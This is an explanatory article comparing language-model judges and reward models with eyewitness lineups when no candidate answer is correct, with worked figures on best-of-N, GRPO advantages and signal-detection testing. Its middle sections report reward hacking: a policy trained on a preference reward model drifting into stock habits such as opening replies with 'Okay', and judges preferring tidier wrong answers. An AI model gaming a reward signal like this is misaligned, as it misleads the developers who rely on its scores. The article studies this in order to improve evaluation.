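# Language-model judges when no candidate is correct: what target-absent police lineups teach

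## Lineups without the culprit and candidate sets without a correct answer

A police lineup tests a witness's memory. The police show the witness a small group of people, in person, in photographs or on video, and ask whether the culprit is among them. One member is the suspect, whom the police think may be guilty. The rest are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent and who ideally fit the witness's description about as well as the suspect does. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by picking no one.

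Sometimes the police suspect an innocent person and the lineup doesn't include the culprit. Many witnesses pick someone anyway, often whoever looks most like the person they remember. Psychologists have studied this error for decades and tested ways of running lineups that might reduce it.

Systems built on language models now face a similar problem. A developer has one model write several answers to a question and a second model, the judge, choose the best. If every answer is wrong, a judge that has to choose will return a wrong answer. The similarity suggests borrowing safeguards from eyewitness research, though nobody seems to have tried lineup procedures as such on model judges. The case for each safeguard therefore rests on related tests of models or, where there are none, on analogy.

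### What a witness can get right and wrong

The International Association of Chiefs of Police asks for at least six members in a lineup as a matter of policy, while England uses nine-member video lineups, according to *Eyewitness Identification Around the World*. Researchers distinguish a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit, from a target-absent lineup, which contains an innocent suspect but not the culprit. In laboratory studies, researchers know which kind they are showing because they staged the crime. Participants watch the crime, usually on video, and then see a lineup with either the culprit's face or an innocent replacement.

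Three responses and two kinds of lineup make six possible outcomes. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) set these out as a grid in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*. The version below adds counts from a large experiment that Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalysed in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*. The counts are for participants who saw six faces at once.

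| Witness's response | Target-present (1,390 lineups) | Target-absent (1,383 lineups) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | 895, correct | about 93, false |
| Picks a filler | 211, false | about 467, false |
| Picks no one | 284, a miss | 823, a correct rejection |

The experimenters designated no innocent suspect in the target-absent lineups, so the split in the last column is an estimate that assigns one sixth of the 560 picks to an innocent suspect. Of the witnesses who viewed these lineups, 40% picked someone, and all 560 picks were errors.

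The police can tolerate most of those errors. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) note in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* that a filler is in no danger of arrest, but a witness who picks an innocent suspect supports a suspicion the police already had. Such mistakes have sent people to prison. In *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups*, Kellen and McAdoo (2022) report 232 exonerations since 1992 from the Innocence Project, a US organisation that works to free the wrongly convicted. Of these, 63% were in cases with a mistaken identification from a lineup.

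In real investigations, nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty. Wixted and Mickes also reanalyzed a field study with the Houston police, in which 114 of 348 witnesses picked the suspect, 104 picked a filler and 130 picked no one. The filler picks are wrong, but the counts alone cannot show how many of the 114 suspects were guilty. By fitting a statistical model to the witnesses' choices and stated confidence, Wixted and Mickes estimated that 65% of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. They know of no other such estimate for any police force. The method recovered the true proportions fairly well when they tested it on laboratory data with the labels removed, so the estimate is believable for Houston, but it gives little information about other cities.

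### How a model chooses among answers

A judge, in the usual sense, is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains the question, one or more candidate answers and some criteria. A reward model does a similar job without a written verdict. It gives answer *a* to question *q* a numerical score, R(q, a), and it learns to do so from pairs in which someone preferred one answer, a⁺, to another, a⁻. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, write out a common training objective, which is to minimise the average of

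−log σ(R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻))

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores enters. Add ten points to every answer to a question and the total stays where it was, so this training does not by itself fix a score above which an answer counts as correct.

In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for rating an answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers. Some pairwise prompts allow a tie, but tied answers may both be wrong. When there are many answers, a developer can rank them by combining pairwise verdicts through voting or a tournament, or can give the judge the whole list and ask for the best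 one.

Best-of-N, the simplest way to turn scores into a choice, generates N answers, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. Even with pointwise scoring, the choice is a comparison, because the winner only has to beat the other N − 1 answers. A wrong answer that scores 3 out of 10 wins if the rest score 2. The method can decline the whole set only if someone adds a pass mark or a reject option, which is an explicit way to answer that no candidate is acceptable.

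The harm from a set of wrong answers depends on how the judge's choice is used. Often the chosen answer goes straight to the user. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions in which a judge replaced majority voting and either selects one model's answer or merges parts of several. Developers also use pairwise verdicts to rank models. If both answers are wrong, one model can still win the comparison, and the ranking will not show that its answer was wrong.

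Training is the third use, and here an error changes the model itself. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and grades each attempt against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the two correct attempts have a positive advantage and the two wrong ones have a negative advantage.

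Suppose all four attempts are wrong. With a checker that gives only 1 or 0, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. With graded scores from a judge, some wrong attempts can score above the average. If the scores are −2, −2, −2 and −1, where anything below zero is a failure, the average is −1.75. The last attempt is 0.75 above it, so training reinforces a wrong answer because it is less bad than the others. Garg, Zhang and colleagues identified this flaw in their 2025 paper *CoRPO*, and they expect it to be common early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail.

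### How often every candidate is wrong

A candidate set is the set of answers that a judge or reward model receives for one question. It is answer-present if it contains at least one correct answer and answer-absent if it contains none. Coverage is the share of candidate sets that are answer-present.

Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) measured coverage in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*. Their problems supply a graph of causes and effects and ask, for example, for a set of variables that removes confounding between two of them. The problems were chosen because they have more than one correct answer, and a program can check each answer exactly. The main comparison used 1,111 sets of eight answers to 126 problems. Of these sets, 576 (51.8%) contained a valid answer, and in the other 535 all eight answers were wrong.

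Coverage limits the accuracy of any method that must return one of the candidates. On these sets, a language-model judge returned a valid answer 27.4% of the time and a reward model 30.5%. Dividing by coverage gives their success rates on the sets that contained a valid answer, about 53% for the judge and about 59% for the reward model. Roughly two thirds of the judge's wrong selections came from answer-absent sets, where no choice could be right. No selector in the comparison could decline to choose, so each of the 535 answer-absent sets produced a false acceptance, the selection of a wrong candidate when no valid one is present.

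Better selection cannot help when no candidate is correct. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), rules that combined a judge's rankings with the number of times each answer occurred reached about 71% accuracy on sets of eight. These rules could pick a correct answer that wrong ones outnumbered, but only if it was in the set. A judge that merges candidates, like the biomedical one, might occasionally assemble a correct answer from wrong ones.

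If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, a set of K attempts has coverage 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. The first attempt was valid in 24.8% of Vaidya and colleagues' sets, and with ρ = 0.248 and K = 8 the formula gives about 90%. Actual coverage is much lower because a model tends to solve some problems repeatedly and fail others every time. Answer-absent sets are therefore concentrated among the hard questions, where a user most needs a warning.

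The 51.8% coverage figure depends on the problems used. Vaidya and colleagues found coverage of 23.1% on a broader and harder collection of 498 problems, and 84.3% on a set of yes-or-no decisions about the size of causal effects. Stronger generators also raise coverage. When a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, their own checking program selected a valid one 68.5% of the time, so coverage must have been at least that high. The models in these tests are small by the standards of late 2026. A leading model would presumably leave fewer candidate sets without a correct answer on the same problems, but it would also be given harder ones.

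Larger-scale training runs also produce many candidate sets without a correct answer. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tracked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it trained on mathematics questions, making 16 attempts at each. Early in training, nearly 45% of the groups of 16 attempts contained no correct one. By the end, the share was still about 35%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

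A judge that is allowed to decline can go wrong for two reasons. It may be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, or it may tell them apart well enough but accept answers too readily or too rarely. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long applied to recognition memory, has a separate measure for each. Sensitivity is how well a decision-maker separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of how readily it accepts them. The criterion is how much evidence it requires before accepting an answer.

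Both come from two rates. For a judge that accepts or declines single answers, the hit rate H is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

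A d′ of zero means the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means the judge is strict, and a negative c means it is lenient. The formulas assume that the evidence follows one bell curve for correct answers and another of equal width for incorrect answers.

Suppose one judge accepts 84% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 50% and 16%. Both have a d′ of 1, and on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers both are right 67% of the time. But c is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, and the first accepts about three times as many incorrect answers. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of difference between two small models tested on when to call a software tool. The models' balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other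 called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

A judge can also fail on both counts. On their harder problems, Vaidya and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter judge that gave its top validity score to 78% of all candidates. Since only 23.1% of the sets held any valid answer, the judge must have given that score to at least seven in ten of the invalid answers. The answers it selected were valid no more often than the first answer in each set, so a stricter pass mark alone would probably not have been enough.

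Lineups do not fit the two formulas neatly, because a witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup. A filler pick from a target-present lineup is an acceptance, but of the wrong person. A common workaround counts only suspect picks. In the experiment tabulated above, H is then 895 out of 1,390, or 0.64, and FA is about 93 out of 1,383, or 0.07. These rates give a c of roughly 0.6 and a d′ of roughly 1.9, which is close to the 1.96 that Wixted and Mickes obtained from a model of the full lineup. Yang and colleagues report critics' objection that the workaround ignores filler picks and rejections. The objection also applies to judges choosing from a set, since a judge can correctly detect that a good answer is present and then choose a bad one.

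### Where the comparison fits and where it does not

| Police lineup | Selection among answers |
|---|---|
| Witness | Judge or reward model |
| Culprit | A correct answer |
| Lineup members | Candidate answers |
| Target-present lineup | Answer-present set |
| Target-absent lineup | Answer-absent set |
| Share of lineups with the culprit (estimated at 35% in Houston) | Coverage (51.8% in the causal-reasoning study) |
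| Rejecting the lineup | Using a reject option |

A witness compares faces with a memory and cannot return to the scene to check it, but a language-model judge can often work out the answer itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) prompts the judge to reason through the problem before saying whether a student's reasoning leads to the correct answer. A judge that can solve the problem has a standard that does not depend on the other candidates, but one that cannot is in the position of a witness with a poor memory.

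Eyewitness researchers also recommend testing a witness's memory of a suspect only once, because the test can contaminate the memory. A language-model judge carries nothing over between fresh runs, so a developer can show it the same candidates repeatedly, in different orders or under different instructions, and compare the verdicts.

The last difference works against the judge. A proper lineup has one suspect, so most false picks land on fillers. Researchers estimate the risk to an innocent suspect in a fair lineup by dividing the rate of false picks by the number of members, as in the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*. That is how 560 false picks became about 93 picks of an innocent suspect. A candidate set normally has no fillers, so its nearest police equivalent is a lineup made up entirely of suspects. The system may accept any answer in the set, so all 560 false picks would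 count.

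## Picking the closest match: how relative judgement produces the error

In *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, the psychologist Gary Wells (1984) argued that witnesses pick someone from a lineup that doesn't contain the culprit because they tend to choose the member who most resembles the culprit relative to the other members. He called this a relative judgement. A witness who makes an absolute judgement instead compares each face with memory and picks someone only if the match passes a cut-off.

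When the culprit is in the lineup, both methods often lead to the same face, because the culprit is usually the closest match. When the culprit is missing, the methods lead to different results. Some member of the lineup is always the closest match, so a witness who only compares the members will always find someone to pick. Wells, Small and colleagues (*Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, 1998) observed that this process gives the witness no way to conclude that the culprit is absent.

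Wells expected witnesses with poor memories to rely more on comparison. To test this, he staged the theft of a video game in front of 192 students, who believed it was real. Half of them first saw a blank lineup, which contains only people known to be innocent, and then saw a second lineup. Students who picked no one from the blank lineup were less likely to make a false identification from the second than students who had picked someone. The blank lineup separated more reliable witnesses from less reliable ones, but it couldn't show whether the less reliable ones were comparing lineup members, since a witness who accepts any passable likeness would also pick someone from it.

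### Taking the culprit away

Wells and colleagues thought that perhaps the best evidence for relative judgement was an experiment Wells published in 1993. He staged a crime separately for each of 200 witnesses. Half of them saw a lineup of six photographs that included the culprit. The other half saw only the other five photographs, a procedure known as removal without replacement. Because no photograph was added, a new face could not explain any difference between the two groups' choices. The researchers told every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and every witness was free to pick no one.

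If the witnesses who pick the culprit truly recognise him, they should pick no one when he is missing. In the full lineup, 54% picked the culprit and 21% picked no one, so about 75% should have picked no one from the shorter lineup without him.

| Response | Culprit present | Culprit removed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 3% | 6% | +3 |
| Face 2 | 13% | 38% | +25 |
| Face 3 (the culprit) | 54% | – | −54 |
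| Face 4 | 3% | 12% | +9 |
| Face 5 | 3% | 7% | +4 |
| Face 6 | 3% | 5% | +2 |
| No one | 21% | 32% | +11 |

Only 32% of witnesses rejected the lineup without the culprit. Of the 54 percentage points that the culprit had attracted, 11 became rejections and 43 went to innocent people. More than half of those 43 points went to face 2, which was already the most common wrong choice. Different witnesses saw the two lineups, so we can't tell what any one witness would have done. But about four in five of those who would have picked the culprit seem to have picked someone else.

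With 100 witnesses in each group, chance could explain some or all of the 11-point rise in rejections, but the gap between 32% and the predicted 75% is far too wide for chance to explain. "It's hard to see that he's not there," Wells said of the witnesses' difficulty in a 2017 address, reported in *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* from the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

### The same errors from a low standard

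A witness who judges absolutely can make the same mistakes. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) describes an explanation by Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund. When the witness's standard is low enough for two faces to pass, the witness picks the better match. If the police remove that face, the other one still passes, so the witness picks it instead.

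This explanation fits Wells's percentages if, out of every hundred witnesses, 54 would have picked the culprit and a second face also passed for about 43 of them. Only the culprit passed for the other 11, so they reject the lineup when the culprit is absent. Adding the 21 who would have rejected it anyway gives a total of 32 rejections.

The standard doesn't have to be very low. If a witness considers five innocent faces separately and wrongly accepts each with probability f, the chance of rejecting all five is (1 − f)⁵, which is 0.32 when f is about 0.20. A witness who correctly turns down four innocent faces out of five would still pick someone from 68% of these lineups. The calculation shows how a modest error rate per face adds up, but it treats the faces as independent and equally tempting, and face 2 was clearly more tempting than the rest.

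"Relative judgement" acquired a second meaning when researchers turned Wells's verbal theory into mathematical models. In these models, a witness can compare lineup members and still pick no one if the best match's lead is too small. Yang and colleagues describe two of them. The WITNESS model measures the lead over the second-best match, and the Ensemble model measures it over the lineup average.

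The table below applies four rules to three invented lineups. The numbers are match strengths, meaning how well each face fits the witness's memory.

| Rule | Culprit present: 8, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 | Culprit removed: 5, 4, 3, 3, 1 | One innocent face stands out: 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the closest match | Picks the culprit | False pick | False pick |
| Pick the best if it reaches 4 | Picks the culprit | False pick | False pick |
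| Pick the best if it reaches 6 | Picks the culprit | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pick the best if it leads the next by 2 | Picks the culprit | Rejects | False pick |

The first two rules give identical results, so removing the culprit doesn't show whether a witness has no standard or a low one. A witness using the last rule rejects the shortened lineup because no remaining face stands out, even though that rule is also relative.

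WITNESS can also mix the two kinds of judgement. If the weight on the comparison is w and the weight on the best match alone is 1 − w, the evidence for picking someone is

(1 − w) × best + w × (best − next) = best − w × next

The witness picks the best match when its strength exceeds a fixed standard plus w times the strength of the runner-up, where w is the weight the witness gives to the comparison. This kind of relative rule is therefore an absolute rule whose standard rises with the strength of the runner-up. If runners-up are about equally strong in every lineup, a researcher can explain the same choices with either a larger w or a higher fixed standard. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs lineups whose runners-up differ sharply in strength.

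### Lineups on which the theories disagree

*Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models* (Smith, Ying and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of this kind. The first compared low-similarity lineups, whose members don't look much like the culprit, with high-similarity ones. A witness with a fixed standard should reject more of the low-similarity lineups, because even the best match is weak. A witness who judges by how far the best match is ahead of the others should reject more of the high-similarity lineups, because no face stands out.

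Witnesses correctly rejected the low-similarity lineups more often, and with greater confidence, as the absolute models predict. The second experiment compared fair lineups with biased ones, in which the suspect stands out from the fillers. Witnesses rejected the biased lineups more often than the fair ones, again with greater confidence, whereas relative models predict that biased lineups should be harder to reject. Smith and colleagues concluded that purely relative models are not viable.

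One result did fit a relative judgement. Witnesses who picked the suspect were more confident when the lineup was biased. Wells and colleagues report the same effect from an earlier experiment with culprit-absent lineups, in which witnesses were more confident in picking an innocent suspect who was the only member to fit the description. In that earlier experiment, however, the makeup of the lineup had no effect on how often witnesses picked someone, which conflicts with the newer experiments. Comparison may affect how confident witnesses feel even if a fixed standard mostly determines whether they pick anyone.

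Other researchers tried to change the witness's strategy directly, whereas much of the older evidence linking strategy to error relied only on witnesses' accounts of how they decided. In one study that Wells and colleagues cite, witnesses who described eliminating faces one by one made more false identifications than those who said a face "just popped out". But a poor memory could lead a witness both to eliminate faces one by one and to choose the wrong person.

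Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019), in *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*, instead told participants which strategy to use. Across four experiments, correct and false identification rates were similar whichever instruction participants received. Mah (2019) presented the project under the same title a month later and reported 472 participants in the three experiments completed by then. Mah (2020), in *Improving lineup effectiveness through manipulation of eyewitness judgment strategies*, reports two experiments, with 192 and 584 participants, that added a ranking task meant to make people compare the faces. Again, there was no substantial difference.

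All of this work comes from one group at the University of Victoria, and some of the data may overlap. Also, a witness told to judge each face against memory may still compare the faces in view. The experiments are good evidence that telling witnesses which strategy to use does little to protect an innocent suspect, but weaker evidence about how witnesses decide.

Comparing faces can provide some useful information even when the first choice is wrong. In one experiment by McAdoo and Gronlund, 53 students studied 100 faces, half of them once and half three times. The students then saw sets of three faces, each containing one they had studied, and ranked the three from most to least likely to have been studied. When the studied face missed first place, it came second 55% of the time if seen once and 62% if seen three times. Guessing between the remaining two places would have put it second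 50% of the time.

However, every set in that experiment contained a studied face, and the students knew it. A ranking can help a witness identify a culprit who is in the lineup, but it can't show that the culprit is missing.

On this evidence, Wells was right about the error, but comparison alone probably doesn't explain it. The remedy depends on the cause. A witness or judge whose standard is too low needs a higher one, while one that only ranks the candidates has no standard to raise and needs to be given one. Researchers have to infer how human witnesses decide by studying their choices and confidence, but they can read part of a reward model's process from its training formula.

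### No score that means "acceptable"

Most reward models trained on human preferences use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the modern version. If answers A and B to the same question have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

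P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A one-point lead gives a preference probability of σ(1), or about 73%, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −50 and −51. Only the gap matters, so a constant added to both scores cancels out. The constant can differ between questions, because each comparison involves two answers to the same question. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer to one question a score of 1 and a wrong answer 0, while on another question it gives a wrong answer 6 and a worse one 5. These scores fit the human preferences for the two questions equally well, yet a pass mark of 3 would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong answers scored 6 and 5.

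More comparisons of the same kind don't solve this, because they don't record whether the preferred answer was any good. If both answers are wrong, training still raises the score of the preferred one relative to the other.

A trained reward model gives each answer a numeric score and uses the same network for every question, so high scores may correlate with correctness to some extent. A developer can measure that correlation by scoring answers already known to be right or wrong, but the comparisons used to train the model don't guarantee it. Some newer reward models add a reject option, which requires information that ordinary comparisons leave out.

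The reward model scores each answer separately, much as a witness using absolute judgement compares each face with memory, but it has no cut-off below which it rejects an answer. Best-of-N with such a model therefore applies the first rule in the table of invented lineups and picks the closest match, however poor. This part of the comparison follows from the formula and needs no experiment.

### Rewarding the best of four failures

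Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also lacks a cut-off, since it measures each attempt against its group's average. Suppose a model makes four attempts, all wrong, and a reward model scores them −3, −2.5, −2 and −1. The scores have a mean of −2.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.74.

| Score of wrong answer | Advantage before scaling | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
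|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.875 | −1.18 |
| −2.5 | −0.375 | −0.51 |
| −2 | +0.125 | +0.17 |
| −1 | +1.125 | +1.52 |

Training makes the last two answers more likely, and the last one much more so. Adding 10 to every score, which the Bradley–Terry formula permits, changes the scores to 7, 7.5, 8 and 9 but leaves the advantages the same, so four failures would get the same advantages as four excellent answers whose scores had the same spacing.

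A checker that marks answers only correct or incorrect would give all these attempts 0, so it would reinforce none of them. If the last attempt had been correct, the rewards would have been 0, 0, 0 and 1, and that attempt's scaled advantage would have been 1.73. The wrong answer that the reward model scores highest gets 1.52, about 88% as much.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a difference too small to mean anything as much influence as a large one. If the four scores were a hundred times closer together, the last column would be the same. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division in their own training, which avoids this problem, but they still use the group average as the reference point.

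Reinforcing a wrong answer isn't always harmful. An attempt that uses the right method but makes an error in the last line is a better starting point than nonsense, and a checker that gives both 0 doesn't reward the difference. The benefit depends on whether the reward model ranks wrong answers higher the closer they come to a correct solution.

Baldo and colleagues show what can happen when the ranking tracks something else. They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to reply to counselling patients and write short stories, with 16 responses in each group. When a preference reward model supplied the only reward, its scores kept rising, but performance on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and performance on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay" and almost all the stories contained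 the word "galactic".

These tasks have no single correct answer, so the experiment is only analogous to training on answer-absent sets, but the scoring works the same way. Unless every response in a group gets the same score, at least one scores above average, and training reinforces it regardless of why it scored higher.

To counter this, Baldo and colleagues had another language model look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked each response for those habits and subtracted 0.5 points for each one it found. Final benchmark results improved to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. But the group average limits the penalties too. A penalty can discourage a habit only while at least one of the 16 responses in the group avoids it, because subtracting 0.5 from all of them leaves every advantage unchanged.

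### Accurate rankings of models that may all fail

Comparisons can give a good ranking of models even when the judge often has to choose between two wrong answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, factual recall and other subjects. They ranked between 10 and 27 language models on each benchmark. A judge saw two models' answers to the same question, without the solution, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. The Bradley–Terry formula then turned the choices into a strength score for each model.

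Remeli and Hardt compared these rankings with rankings by actual accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, as judge, the Spearman correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks (1 would mean an identical order). On those four, between 6% and 8.9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On MMLU Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, this was about 4 of the 66 pairs among the 12 ranked models.

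The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The judge could answer only 4.9% of them correctly, and its comparisons put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order. When the same judge instead marked each answer correct or incorrect, 38.2% of pairs were in the wrong order. Comparison also did better for two of the three other weak judges in the study. With o3, a much stronger OpenAI model that answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, the two methods performed about equally well. Replacing comparisons with separate verdicts can therefore make a ranking worse if the judge is weak.

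About 58% of the answer pairs contained either two correct answers or two wrong ones, so the judge couldn't use correctness to choose between them. When Remeli and Hardt ranked models using only these pairs, the rankings were less accurate but still useful, with 16% of model pairs in the wrong order.

Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps repeating text after its final answer. Answers with echo were more often wrong, and judges tended to mark them down. To test whether the repetition itself influenced the judge, Remeli and Hardt added repeated text to one answer in each of 500 pairs of answers to reasoning tasks, using o3 as the judge.

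When both answers were correct or both were wrong, the judge originally chose the first answer, A, 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A reduced this to 29%, and adding repetition to the second answer raised it to 81%. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

So a judge faced with two wrong answers may pick the tidier one. Over thousands of questions, that habit can help rank models, because models that avoid repetition also tend to answer more questions correctly. It doesn't help a user who receives the chosen answer to a single question, because that answer is still wrong. The ranking could become less reliable if developers trained their models to win such comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt did not test.

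Like a reward model's scores, the strength scores are only relative. The top model in such a ranking might answer 90% of the questions correctly or 9%, and someone has to check its answers against known solutions to find out which. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their method "does not detect collective incompetence". They also dropped models that scored no better than a minimum level, such as 25% on a graduate-level science test, so their experiments didn't include a contest in which every model failed.

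## Testing a judge on sets with the correct answer removed

Most tests of a judge use sets that contain a correct answer and count how often the judge picks it. Kim and Jung (2026) observe in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* that multiple-choice tests of language models usually have the same design. Such a test can't show what a judge does when the correct answer is missing, and a judge that handles that case worse can score higher on it.

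Suppose a developer has to choose between two judges, each of which can accept one candidate or reject the whole set.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts something, answer-present sets | 95% | 80% |
| Accepts something, answer-absent sets | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | −0.95 | 0 |

For judge A, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so the difference is 1.39 and minus half the sum is −0.95. For judge B, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so the difference is 1.68 and minus half the sum is 0. Judge B is better at telling the two kinds of set apart and has no bias either way, while judge A is very lenient. On a test with only answer-present sets, judge A would score higher, at 95% against 80%.

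On 1,000 sets, half of them answer-absent, A would accept a wrong answer from 300 of the answer-absent sets and B from 100. But B would reject 100 of the answer-present sets and A only 25. If both errors count equally, A makes more correct accept-or-reject decisions than B only when coverage is above about 73%. Coverage in the main comparison by Vaidya and colleagues was 51.8%.

These figures measure acceptance, not whether the judge picked the right candidate, so a test also needs the rate of correct picks.

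*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies the same formulas to accept-or-reject verdicts from 14 judges. The meaning of c's sign depends on what a paper counts as a hit, so it needs checking before published values are compared. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a hit means rejecting a flawed answer, so a negative c means the judge rejects readily.

### Building the paired sets

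A developer with a collection of questions and known answers can run the test in six steps.

1. For each question, build an answer-present set with one correct candidate and several wrong ones. Then build an answer-absent set by putting another wrong answer in place of the correct one.
2. Check that every candidate in the answer-absent set really is wrong.
3. Shuffle the candidates and show the judge each set in a fresh run.
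4. Include the same reject option in both kinds of set.
5. For answer-present sets, count correct picks, wrong picks and rejections. For answer-absent sets, count false acceptances and correct rejections.
6. Repeat the scoring on only those questions where the judge reliably picks the correct answer when it is present.

A simpler version deletes the correct answer without replacing it, as Wells did with the culprit's photograph. This avoids adding a new wrong answer that might be unusually tempting. But it also leaves the judge with one fewer candidate, and so one fewer chance to accept a wrong answer.

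Step 2 can take a lot of work. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate once it has the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus". If a developer removes that option, "an embryo" becomes defensible, because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues therefore kept only questions with a single exact answer and left out those whose options form a sequence.

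They had GPT-4o sort the questions and checked a sample of 200 by hand. The model and the human checkers agreed on 72.4% of them, so some unsuitable questions probably got through. (They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance and can't be higher than raw agreement, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.)

Some tasks have no single correct answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied 11 rating tasks where a rater may find more than one rating reasonable, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. The usual validation method, which requires each human rater to choose one rating per item, selected judges that performed as much as 30% worse than those selected when raters could mark every reasonable rating. For tasks like these, a developer could ask several people to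 mark every acceptable candidate and treat a set as answer-absent only if nobody marks any.

Step 6 helps distinguish whether a judge accepts a wrong candidate because it can't solve the question or because it fails to notice that the correct answer is missing. Kim and Jung rescore each model on the questions it answered correctly in every repeated run. Claude Sonnet 5 picked the correct answer to 96.7% of their mathematics questions. When they removed the correct answers to the questions it had always got right, it rejected only 80.6% of the sets, even with a stated penalty for wrong choices. Its failure to reject the other 19.4% is hard to explain by ignorance of the answer.

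### A decision model that selects well and rejects badly

In *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026), Zhong, Li and Lai followed most of this procedure with Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026), TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida presents it as a model for fast decisions that software can use directly. The user supplies a situation, a question and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option rather than text. TypeSafe recommends including an option such as "none of the above" so that the model can reject the rest.

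Zhong and colleagues gave Jev three candidates and a None option. Their simplest problems had the form a + b − c, for example 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641. The answer-present set contained the correct number, one that was 2 too low and one that was 3 too high. The answer-absent set replaced the correct number with one that was 1 too high.

| Task | Correct picks, answer present | Correct rejections, answer absent |
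|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 99 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Same numbers, result supplied | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Purchase totals | 94 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Stock updates | 127 of 128 | 14 of 128 |
| Refund rules | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Logical eligibility rules | 64 of 64 | 64 of 64 |

Jev rejected every answer-absent set when the task needed no calculation, so it had no general difficulty with the None option. But it often failed to reject these sets when the task needed even simple arithmetic. In a separate run, it rejected 66% of answer-absent sets when the problem had one addition or subtraction and 4% when it had two. Even with two operations on single-digit numbers, it rejected only 56%, though it picked the correct answer every time it was present.

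Zhong and colleagues tested whether Jev could tell that the candidates were wrong by asking about each one separately, in two formats. One used Jev's native true/false question type, and the other posed the same question as a choice between the options "true" and "false". The requests differed only in the field that sets the question type. They counted a set as correct only if all three verdicts were right.

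| Format | Answer present | Answer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a candidate or None | 99% | 7% |
| True/false, posed as a choice | 61% | 27% |
| Native true/false | 97% | 99% |

When offered 642, 639 and 644 as answers to 674 + 27 − 60, Jev accepted 639 in the first two formats and rejected all three numbers in the native true/false format. Judging each candidate separately was therefore not enough. The format of the question also mattered, but outsiders can't examine why because Jev's internals aren't public. A developer should test a judge in the exact format the finished system will use. Even the native format got only 58% of answer-present sets and 66% of answer-absent sets right when the problems had five operations.

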